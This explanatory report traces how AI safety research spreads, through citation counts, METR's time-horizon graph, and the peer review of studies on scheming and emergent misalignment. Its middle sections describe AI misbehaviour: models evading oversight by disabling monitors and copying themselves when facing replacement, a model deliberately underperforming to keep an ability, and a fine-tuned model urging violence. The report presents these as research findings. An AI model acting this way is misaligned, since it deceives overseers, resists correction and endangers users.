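The Pile is clearly EleutherAI's work, since the paper lists EleutherAI as the affiliation, but it may not count as the work of an alignment nonprofit. EleutherAI became a nonprofit only in early 2023, after the paper was released, and it describes safety as one of three areas of its work, alongside open-source AI and the science of how models learn. Someone comparing alignment nonprofits could reasonably count all of EleutherAI's citations, only those to its safety papers, or none.

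The counts are also unreliable. Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICLR 2021 Paper* (2026) used citations in research papers and patents to rank MMLU fourth among that conference's papers in March 2026. Yet Awesome LLM Papers gave it only 330 citations in October 2025, which must be a small fraction of the true number. Rankless' *Dan Hendrycks*, which draws on the open index OpenAlex, showed 15,200 citations for all 108 of his works in June 2026, nearly twice TopSciNet's figure for the previous year. Rankless' *Stella Biderman* showed about 5,000 citations in April 2026 for all her work, which includes the Pile and Pythia, so those two together had at most that many in OpenAlex.

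### Using a tool and accepting an idea

Shared tools are a scientific contribution. When EleutherAI released its first models, almost no large language models were open to outside researchers. Pythia later let researchers study the training process as well as the finished model. In one study described by EleutherAI, researchers wanted to predict which passages a large model would memorise, since these might include personal information. Partly trained versions of the same model predicted this better than fully trained smaller models. Outsiders couldn't have run this study on a commercial model whose developer released only the final version.

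WMDP has been useful to people working directly on safety. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Prophet Arena*, O'Brien and colleagues and a separate team at Anthropic both used WMDP to test whether removing harmful information from training data makes a model safer. Without a common test, each team would have had to write its own questions, and their results would have been harder to compare.

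Researchers can use a tool without accepting, or even knowing, its makers' views. A company that reports an MMLU score takes no position on the Center for AI Safety's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, and may use the score to advertise a more powerful model. The center has warned against assuming that benchmarks measure safety. "Safetywashing", a paper by its researchers accepted at NeurIPS in 2024, found that scores on most benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, rise with a model's general ability. A developer can therefore appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model.

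Citations to HarmBench and WMDP are better evidence of influence on safety research, because the benchmarks reflect a view about which dangers deserve attention. Someone who tries to lower a model's WMDP score is at least working on a problem that the center helped to define. But the same unlearning technique might remove either weapons knowledge or copyrighted novels. *Distinguishable Deletion*, for example, tests its method on WMDP and on a benchmark that uses text from Harry Potter and BBC News. A researcher interested only in copyright could cite WMDP because other unlearning papers do.

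Academics used the Pile even though it hadn't been peer reviewed, as they did Redwood's causal scrubbing, because they could see for themselves that it was useful. EleutherAI's *Publications and Preprints* lists it as a preprint, with no conference or journal. A dataset's usefulness is easier to test than that of a theory of alignment. Researchers can train a model on the Pile and measure the result within weeks, whereas they would have to read MIRI's arguments closely to tell whether they were useful.

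## METR's time-horizon report and influence without peer review

In March 2025, METR reported that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling about every seven months. Anyone could use this result after looking at one graph, whereas developers have to run a benchmark like MMLU to get a score. Forecasters and at least one AI company relied on the measure before a conference accepted the paper.

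### How METR measures a time horizon

A benchmark score is a poor guide to what work a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) instead measures models' ability by how long people take to do the same tasks. Its 170 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. People need about 3 seconds to say which of four files is a shell script, 56 minutes to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and 8 hours to make a trading-strategy testing tool many times faster.

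To find these times, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and recorded more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the durations of its successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose lengths METR's researchers estimated.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to its results:

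*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was usually about a fifth as long, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. With those two numbers, the formula gives:

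| Time a person needs | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 22% |

METR's time horizons are averages over many tasks. METR originally measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

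In January 2026 METR (2026) explained that the time horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. Readers had often taken it for the length of time a model can work alone, but models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

Time horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. They extended the line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Reaching that from o3's horizon would take about six and a half doublings, or under four years. Because o3 was above the long-run trend, the line gave a slightly later date, around mid-2029.

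### The figures in 2026

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced some of the tasks, added longer ones and measured 14 models again.

| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks that METR timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
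| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-5's horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

The long-run trend hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models, but the time horizons of some models changed by more than half.

The leading models soon outgrew the revised tasks too. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that leading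 models such as GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

### Six months ahead of the referees

METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the web version of the report, on 19 March 2025. "AI 2027", a widely read scenario of AI overtaking people within a few years, appeared fifteen days later and used METR's trend in its forecasts. In May, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, the half-life. This would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, somewhat longer than the quarter to a sixth that METR measured.

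In August OpenAI included METR's estimate for GPT-5 in the model's safety report. The same month Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used the measure to revise his expectations about when AI would match people. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year.

On 18 September, six months after the release, NeurIPS announced that it had accepted the paper by Kwa and colleagues for its main conference track. In December, when the conference met, the British government's AI Security Institute published its own estimate of how fast the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete was growing.

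Acceptance seems to have made little difference to how people used the graph. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) reported that on some days the whole tech world seemed to be "hanging on the latest update to one graph". Nguyen and Fithian (2026) noted in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that The New York Times had called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire", and that Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders were among those who used the graph to argue for slowing AI down.

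METR had arranged its own review before the release. Kwa and colleagues thanked 22 people for comments on drafts, including Greenblatt and two "AI 2027" authors, which helps explain how forecasters could use the work so quickly. But METR chose these reviewers, and at least two of them, Ajeya Cotra and Rif A. Saurous, later worked with METR. Independent referees at NeurIPS approved the 2025 paper, but nobody refereed the revised horizons that people quoted in 2026.

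### Critics of the tasks

Much of the criticism concerned METR's choice of tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from 2025, pointed out that only 14 tasks were of the lengths that mattered most for comparing the leading models. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning exercises, and AI companies were already training their models on these kinds of tasks. One or two extra successes could therefore raise a model's time horizon considerably without showing that it had improved at other work.

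METR later found an example of this problem in its own data. In a March 2026 research note, it recalculated the horizons without the tasks it had made public (METR 2026). Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR thought Opus 4.6 was probably just good at such tasks. METR named the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

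The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A computer can score them, and doing them requires no knowledge of earlier conversations or of a company's code. Kwa and colleagues had rated the tasks for "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

In November 2026, METR also included work that requires judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the change, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

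### Critics of the human times

A time horizon also depends on whose work METR times. On a small set of real problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A two-hour horizon therefore means roughly two hours of work for a new hire, and much less for someone who knows the project.

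METR ignored failed attempts when it calculated task lengths, although people failed almost half of their attempts at tasks longer than a minute. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that accounting for those failures raised horizons by 28–47%. METR had found a likely error in the opposite direction. Its estimates of task length are noisy, and it has probably most overestimated the tasks that appear longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

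Neither problem seems to affect the trend much. ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR overestimates the length of every task by the same factor, it overestimates every horizon too, and the growth rate stays the same. The trend would change if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

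*BRIDGE* (2026) offered a way to avoid timing people on every new benchmark. It estimates each task's difficulty from models' results, then converts difficulty into human time using tasks whose human completion times researchers already know.

### Critics of the curve and the forecasts

METR's one clear statistical mistake was using software that penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. In March 2026 METR removed the penalty, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Kwa and colleagues had tested the effect of such penalties on the overall trend and found it small. The mistake mattered more once models neared the limit of the available tasks, so the referees had less reason to notice it in 2025.

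Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They let the data determine the relationship and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. Their estimates predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's on all 12 measures they tried. They did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially.

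Extrapolating the trend is riskier than measuring it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's graph with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps are a serious objection to forecasts about ordinary work, but Naam compared tidy tasks with messy ones, and the extrapolations also relied on scores from other benchmarks.

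At least one forecaster who used METR's trend underestimated progress on the kind of task METR measures. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. By March, Cotra already considered this forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), and by November the best models had reached a time horizon of about a working week.

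### Who found the main weaknesses

METR disclosed several of the most important limits itself. In the 2025 paper, it discusses messy tasks, the contractors' slowness and the danger of extrapolating, and it warns that the forecast's error bars leave out most of the real uncertainty. METR later narrowed the claim by adding the word "Software" to the title, which it may have done at referees' request or on its own. In the revised preprint, the range for the arrival of one-month AI still ends in mid-2031 in the introduction and in mid-2030 in the discussion, an inconsistency that a careful referee could have caught.

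Public critics did more to help people understand the 2026 figures than the conference's reviewers did, mainly because they could keep checking after the conference ended. METR had published its code and most of its results, so a forum user and two statisticians could redo the calculations. Nguyen and Fithian list earlier critiques on Substack, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, including one by Gregory Lewis, who had lost the bet about MIRI. METR tested several of these criticisms in its own research notes and adopted some of its critics' caveats.

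Outsiders cannot do this kind of checking when the evidence is secret. Anthropic gave METR internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and kept the right to redact anything non-public. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised METR's central estimate as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can assess METR's reasoning only in part, so they have to rely more on its reputation, much of which comes from the time-horizon work.

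### Apollo's scheming report and "Lessons from a Chimp"

Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deception, reached a wide audience even faster. In December 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues there released "Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming". Scheming means pursuing a goal that the developers don't share while hiding this from them. Apollo gave each model a goal, usually with an instruction to pursue it at all costs, and left files where the model would come across them. In one test, the model could learn from the files that the developers planned to replace it, and it appeared to have a way to copy itself to another server.

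Five of the six models schemed in at least one of the six tests. OpenAI included some of the results in its safety report on o1 that month. The model tried to switch off a monitoring system in 5% of the relevant runs and to copy itself in 2%.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, mostly from the AI Security Institute, criticised this kind of research in "Lessons from a Chimp" (July 2025). They compared it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers had believed that a chimpanzee called Nim was forming sentences, until video recordings showed that he was largely copying his trainers. They thought that researchers on scheming were making similar mistakes by relying too much on striking anecdotes, often working without control conditions or a clear theory of scheming, and describing models in terms of wants and beliefs that the evidence didn't justify. Summerfield and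 colleagues wanted better research on scheming and did not claim that the danger was imaginary.

The criticism applies to some parts of Apollo's report more than others. A few examples can show that a model is *capable* of scheming, which is all the title claims, but not how often it would scheme in normal use. An instruction to pursue a goal at all costs also makes it hard to tell scheming from obedience, though Apollo still saw occasional scheming when it repeated some tests without that instruction. One experiment also had a good control. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of arithmetic questions right when the files gave it a reason to do well, and only 34% when it read in them that a high score would lead the developers to remove its mathematical ability.

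Apollo's next large study, published with OpenAI in September 2025, met more of these demands, although it was not written as a reply. The researchers measured how often models took covert actions across 26 tests, before and after training meant to prevent such actions. For o3, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that models behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to normal use.

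## The emergent misalignment paper and co-authorship with universities

A paper led by Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, went from preprint to *Nature* in under eleven months. It reported that training a language model to write insecure code can make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Four of the preprint's eight authors had university affiliations. *Nature* published the referees' reports, so outsiders can read the academics' objections and the authors' replies.

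### An accidental discovery

Owain Evans left Oxford in 2022 to start Truthful AI. His team was studying how well language models can describe themselves, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, by training it a little further on a small set of examples. In one experiment, the examples showed people preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a guaranteed $50. The model afterwards described its own approach to decisions as "bold", although the examples never mentioned risk.

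The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. When they asked the model for ratings out of 100, it gave the security of its code a 15 and its own alignment a 40. Jan Betley, the paper's first author, told his wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at Warsaw University of Technology, about the ratings. She suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. But it gave surprising answers to harmless questions: it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who had had enough of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

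Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The model gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was 5.9% on 48 further questions that the team had registered in advance.

### What the controls ruled out

Betley and colleagues repeated the training with other data to find out what caused the change.

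| Training data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user didn't ask for | Often misaligned |
| The same tasks with secure code | Not misaligned |
| The same insecure code, requested for a computer security class | Mostly not misaligned |
| Agreeing to harmful requests (a "jailbroken" model) | Far fewer malicious answers |
| Insecure code only when the request contains a trigger | Misaligned only when the trigger is present |
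| Lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 1488 | Misaligned |
| Lists of ordinary numbers | Not misaligned |

The most informative control is the one in which the user requests insecure code for a security class. The code is the same, so neither its flaws nor any sinister words in it can explain the difference in the models' behavior. But the assistant is no longer hiding flaws from a user who trusts it.

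In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans offered a partial explanation of emergent misalignment. A language model plays the part of an assistant, and fine-tuning changes that assistant's character. Someone who sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would be a very strange character, and the model's training data probably describes few people like that. A generally malicious character fits the fine-tuning examples just as well and is more familiar. Evans stressed that nobody has a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn narrow habits without generalising from them.

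The effect also depends on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo was misaligned less often than GPT-4o, and the smaller GPT-4o mini was almost never misaligned unless the researchers asked it for code. Evans suspects that weaker models don't understand why the undisclosed flaws are harmful.

### The referees at *Nature*

Betley and Evans worked at Truthful AI, and Evans was also affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley. Daniel Tan was at University College London, Xuchan Bao at the University of Toronto, and Sztyber-Betley in Warsaw. Niels Warncke worked at another nonprofit, the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Martín Soto at the British government's AI Security Institute. Nathan Labenz was independent.

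"Emergent Misalignment" appeared as a preprint on 24 February 2025. Evans lists it as an oral presentation at ICML that year. *Nature* published a heavily rewritten version, with a ninth author, Megha Srivastava, in January 2026 under the title "Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment".

The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that the referees still disagreed when the review ended. One recommended acceptance and found it "very surprising" that a model would generalise from insecure code to hatred of people. This referee thought the security-class control suggested that a model learns the motives behind an answer as well as the answer itself.

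The other referee was sceptical, calling the observations original "but of questionable significance" because nobody would deliberately fine-tune a product on insecure code. The referee wanted evidence from other subjects, an explanation of the effect and tests of possible defences, and still had "substantial reservations" after a long reply and a revision.

The referee's main objection was that earlier research had already found a single pattern of internal activity that controls whether models refuse requests, which made it unsurprising that narrow training could switch refusals off everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that their paper was not about refusals. A model that no longer refuses requests helps people who ask for something harmful, while theirs gave harmful answers to people who hadn't asked for anything harmful. They had included a jailbroken model to distinguish the two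 behaviors, and it behaved differently from theirs. The referee seems to have misunderstood the paper on this point.

Other criticisms were sound. The paper neither explained the effect nor tested a defence. For models other than GPT-4o, the rate of misaligned answers on the 48 registered questions was around 3% or less. The researchers replied that the exact rate mattered little because they only wanted to show that the effect exists, and they added results for GPT-4.1, which was misaligned much more often. Even a 3% rate is a problem when some of the answers tell users to kill themselves, but a low rate makes it harder to know how general the effect is.

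The referee also disliked the word "emergent", which has a different meaning in the study of complex systems, and suggested "narrow-to-wide misalignment". Betley and colleagues kept the term, at first because other papers already used it. They later cited a common machine learning definition, under which an ability is emergent if large models have it and small ones don't. The title in *Nature* omits the word, but the article uses it.

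The preprint made it easier to answer the request for more evidence. Between February and the revision, other groups had found the same effect after training models on bad medical, legal and financial advice. Betley and colleagues cited these papers, and the editor agreed that they didn't need to repeat the experiments. The referee complained that most of this follow-up work had not been peer reviewed. Still, it provided some of the evidence that got the paper through peer review, which could not have happened if Betley and colleagues had kept their work private until a journal accepted it.

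### What other researchers found

Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. The resulting models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. An OpenAI team found internal features that it interpreted as personas, including a "toxic" one that became more active after such training. The team also found that misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples, or 25% of the medical ones, were bad, and that further training on a small number of good examples largely reversed it.

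Evans thought an experiment at Anthropic answered the complaint that the original set-up was artificial. Anthropic's researchers trained a Claude model on coding tasks much as they would train a product, but some of the tasks allowed it to cheat. As it learned to cheat, it also became deceptive in unrelated situations. When they used it on a real codebase for safety research, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work.

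Academics in Spain and France who commented for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) mostly treated the finding as sound. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School considered the risk low for users of ordinary commercial chatbots and higher for organisations that fine-tune models or buy models fine-tuned by others.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts after training on medical, financial or sports advice. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. It also cites a study by Dickson in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned and even the security-class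 control was somewhat worse than the untrained model. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggest that seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly influence whether the effect appears.

These results can all be right, because the models and training data differ. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect mostly in the largest models, which fits what Evans said about weaker ones. Several independent groups have now produced the effect, so it is real, but the sceptical referee had reason to ask how much of it depended on the dataset.

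Betley and colleagues counted 72 citations of the paper on Google Scholar by the time of their last reply to the referees, a little over seven months after the preprint. MATS, the fellowship for new safety researchers, listed 127 citations in an entry dated May 2026, but it doesn't say which citation index it used, so the two figures may not be comparable.

### What each side brings to joint work

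Nonprofits and companies can often offer money and computing power that university researchers lack. The Center for AI Safety writes in *Compute Cluster* that because large models are expensive to run, many researchers outside industry "are unable to pursue advanced AI safety research". It lets them use a cluster of 256 specialised processors. MATS offers each fellow in its next programme a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food. The previous year's stipend was $15,000 and the computing budget was $12,000.

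Access to models mattered less for the original experiment than one might expect, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning of GPT-4o to the public and its automatic checks did not flag the insecure-code dataset as malicious. Outsiders could not have run Anthropic's follow-up, which used the company's own training process.

Universities contribute people and specialist knowledge. Sztyber-Betley specialises in language model safety and in diagnosing faults in industrial processes. Warsaw University of Technology's *Anna Sztyber‑Betley PhD contributes as co‑author to two publications in Nature* describes her as collaborating with Truthful AI. The partnership continued in a later *Nature* paper on how one model can pass its traits to another through data that looks like noise, led by Alex Cloud and Minh Le of Anthropic. According to Science in Poland, researchers first noticed this by accident while studying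 emergent misalignment.

Nonprofits also train people who might otherwise have stayed in academic jobs or never found a supervisor in the field. Evans has mentored more than 30 junior researchers through MATS and other programmes, according to MATS's *Owain Evans*.

It is harder to show that academics improve a paper's standing with referees. Main conferences hide authors' names from referees, so a famous university shouldn't help much there. Academics help by knowing what referees expect, as did Ben Levinstein, the decision theorist who co-wrote "Cheating Death in Damascus", and the Berkeley researchers who reworked the grokking post. At *Nature*, the corresponding author was Betley, from the nonprofit, and neither referee mentioned the authors' affiliations in their report.

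Joint work also has drawbacks. A fellowship of about three months suits a project that can produce a result quickly. In August 2026, MATS launched a residency of 6 to 24 months because some problems, such as overseeing systems whose work people can no longer check, often need years of concentrated effort. It intended the residency for projects that don't fit "conventional academic or industry settings", and invited applications from people whose best work is confidential or unpublished. Each additional partner also makes it less clear who deserves credit.

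### A network of 200 papers

In *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), social science PhD students, including Anna Thieser, mapped who writes with whom in AI safety. They collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and drew one network of people and another of institutions.

In the network of people, every pair of co-authors on a paper has a link of strength 1/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of authors. If a paper has only two authors, their link has a strength of 1. On a paper with eight authors, like "Emergent Misalignment", each pair's link has a strength of 0.38. This weighting keeps papers with hundreds of authors from dominating the network.

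The strength of the link between two institutions depends on how many authors each has on the paper. If one has *a* authors and the other has *b*, the strength is ln(1 + *ab*). Ten authors split five and five give a strength of 3.26, while a split of nine and one gives 2.30. The researchers assumed that a collaboration is stronger when more people on both sides take part.

They used two measures of importance:

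- **Betweenness centrality** measures how often someone lies on the shortest route between two other people. If Alice and Carol have each written only with Bob, the route from one to the other runs through him. Bob therefore scores well despite having only two co-authors.
- **Eigenvector centrality** is high for an institution with strong links to other institutions that also score highly. Three links to well-connected universities may count for more than ten links to isolated groups.

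Co-authorships linked 95.6% of the institutions, directly or indirectly, into a single network. Elite universities had the highest eigenvector centrality. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked much lower on this measure because they wrote fewer of them with well-connected outsiders.

The researchers also measured whether institutions mostly collaborate with their own kind, such as universities with universities. The score was 0.087, on a scale where 1 means they always do and a score near 0 means the type of institution makes little difference. Thieser and her colleagues compared the field to a "trading zone", where organisations exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy but remain independent.

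People with more than one affiliation connected much of the network. They made up less than 10% of authors but more than 60% of those in the top quarter for betweenness. Most had changed jobs in mid-career, not as students moving to a company or nonprofit after their first papers.

### How far the network can be trusted

The main objections concerned the choice of papers. Thieser and her colleagues built the collection by hand, starting with landmark papers and following forums, social media and the publication lists of prominent researchers. They checked it against four reading lists, including one from Harvard and one from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. A commenter, josh l, called 200 papers "a narrow base" and pointed out that one paper in the collection, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", had about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar. Another commenter estimated that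 adding the publications of MATS and similar programmes would bring the total to 400–500.

Thieser replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated". The team had considered selecting papers by keyword, but feared this would distort the picture of a field whose members use different vocabularies. They agreed that they should eventually compare their results with a larger, less selective collection.

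Hand selection could have produced some of the findings. Searching the publication lists of prominent people brings in papers that share authors, so we would expect nearly everyone to be connected. The finding about people with several affiliations has a similar weakness. The researchers counted affiliations across papers, so most people with several affiliations must have at least two papers in the collection. People with more papers also tend to have more co-authors and to lie on more routes between other people. A fairer test would compare authors who have several affiliations with authors who wrote the same number of papers at one institution.

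*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a larger study, also found that a few links account for most of the connection between groups, though the groups here are AI safety and AI ethics. It covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and 5% of papers supplied over 85% of the links between them. The study includes only conference papers, so it misses the preprints and reports that Thieser's team could include.

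A co-authorship network also doesn't show who uses whose ideas. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published follow-up work on emergent misalignment, but this work creates a link to Truthful AI only if someone there co-wrote it. The company labs may therefore choose co-authors mainly from their own staff while paying close attention to outside research.

### How MATS disappears from the count

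The commenter who wanted more papers from fellowship programmes also suggested that these papers might explain why universities look so central in the network. On a MATS paper, a fellow may list their university, while the mentor lists a lab such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The network shows a university working with a lab, although MATS brought the two people together and paid for much of the work. Thieser and her colleagues agreed that this could create a "coding ambiguity" and promised to check how common it was.

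MATS counts "Emergent Misalignment" among its papers because Tan was a fellow, but Tan listed University College London as his affiliation. The newsletter *Musing 133* introduced the paper with a list of the institutions behind it, which didn't include MATS. Fractional counting divides the paper's 127 citations among the seven organisations its authors listed, so Truthful AI gets about 18 and MATS gets none, though MATS can count all 127 in its own total.

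By December 2026, MATS reported more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations. About a year earlier, it had reported more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations. These totals measure how much research MATS fellows have taken part in. They do not measure how much of it MATS produced, as some entries in the MATS publication list show:

| Paper | Authors | MATS fellows among them |
|---|---|---|
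| "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) | 19 | 1 |
| "Emergent Misalignment" (2025) | 8 | 1 |
| "Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" (2023) | 5 | 1 |
| "Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering" (2023) | 7 | 3 |

Most of the sycophancy paper's authors worked at Anthropic. Giving MATS one nineteenth of the credit would be arbitrary, because a fellow may do much more or less than an average author, and MATS may also have arranged the collaboration. The list also includes an essay on the distribution of wealth after AI. MATS names an author for it but no fellow.

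Authors often thank a fellowship in their acknowledgements, so searching the full text of papers recovers some of the missing credit. The makers of the AI Safety Research Tracker used this method when they ranked MATS first. University announcements can also overstate credit. Warsaw University of Technology's gives equal weight to Sztyber-Betley's work on emergent misalignment and her contribution to *Humanity's Last Exam*, although the first *Nature* paper had nine authors and the second had nearly a thousand contributors.

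## The Proceedings of ILIAD and the Alignment Journal

The referees of the emergent misalignment paper could ask for more experiments, but theoretical work on alignment often has none, so a referee has to judge whether a definition or theorem helps anyone understand future AI systems. Some researchers thought existing venues had too few people who could judge this, and since 2024 they have set up two of their own.

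### Nine papers in eight months

ILIAD, a group that applies mathematics to alignment, held its first conference in Berkeley in August and September 2024, with about 120 attendees. The organisers also started a conference journal and described their experience with it in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a 2025 forum post. They thought that abstract and long-term alignment research still had no suitable academic journal or conference. Academics considered such research "sloppy or unsophisticated" and ignorant of earlier work, while alignment researchers considered academia slow and unwilling to face the hard problems. The organisers saw a lot of truth in both complaints.

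The first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months, which the organisers called "silly". They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, chosen at random, so even with specialists brought together, people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers also admitted that they had little experience of running reviews, struggled to apply a consistent standard, and found the work a burden because it wasn't their main job. Their biggest worry had been getting too few submissions, but they got enough. They judged the overall quality to be good, though as organisers they were not neutral.

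### Paid reviews in 2025

For the second conference, ODYSSEY, held in August 2025, the organisers aimed to finish reviewing within two months. They planned to post submissions publicly so that anyone could review them. They accepted papers in any format, including Microsoft Word. They offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not it favoured the paper. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's contents, strengths and weaknesses. Reviewing cost about $850 a paper.

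The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond to authors after the conference. This may be because the organisers offered payment for reports but not for the discussion that followed, or because the conference deadline had passed. The organisers could not tell which. When they described these results in 2026, they had not yet sent the payments or surveyed the reviewers.

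They had also feared that authors and reviewers would fight over the reviewer abstracts, but there was very little conflict, even though some abstracts were blunt. An anonymous reviewer called a result about random neural networks "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one.

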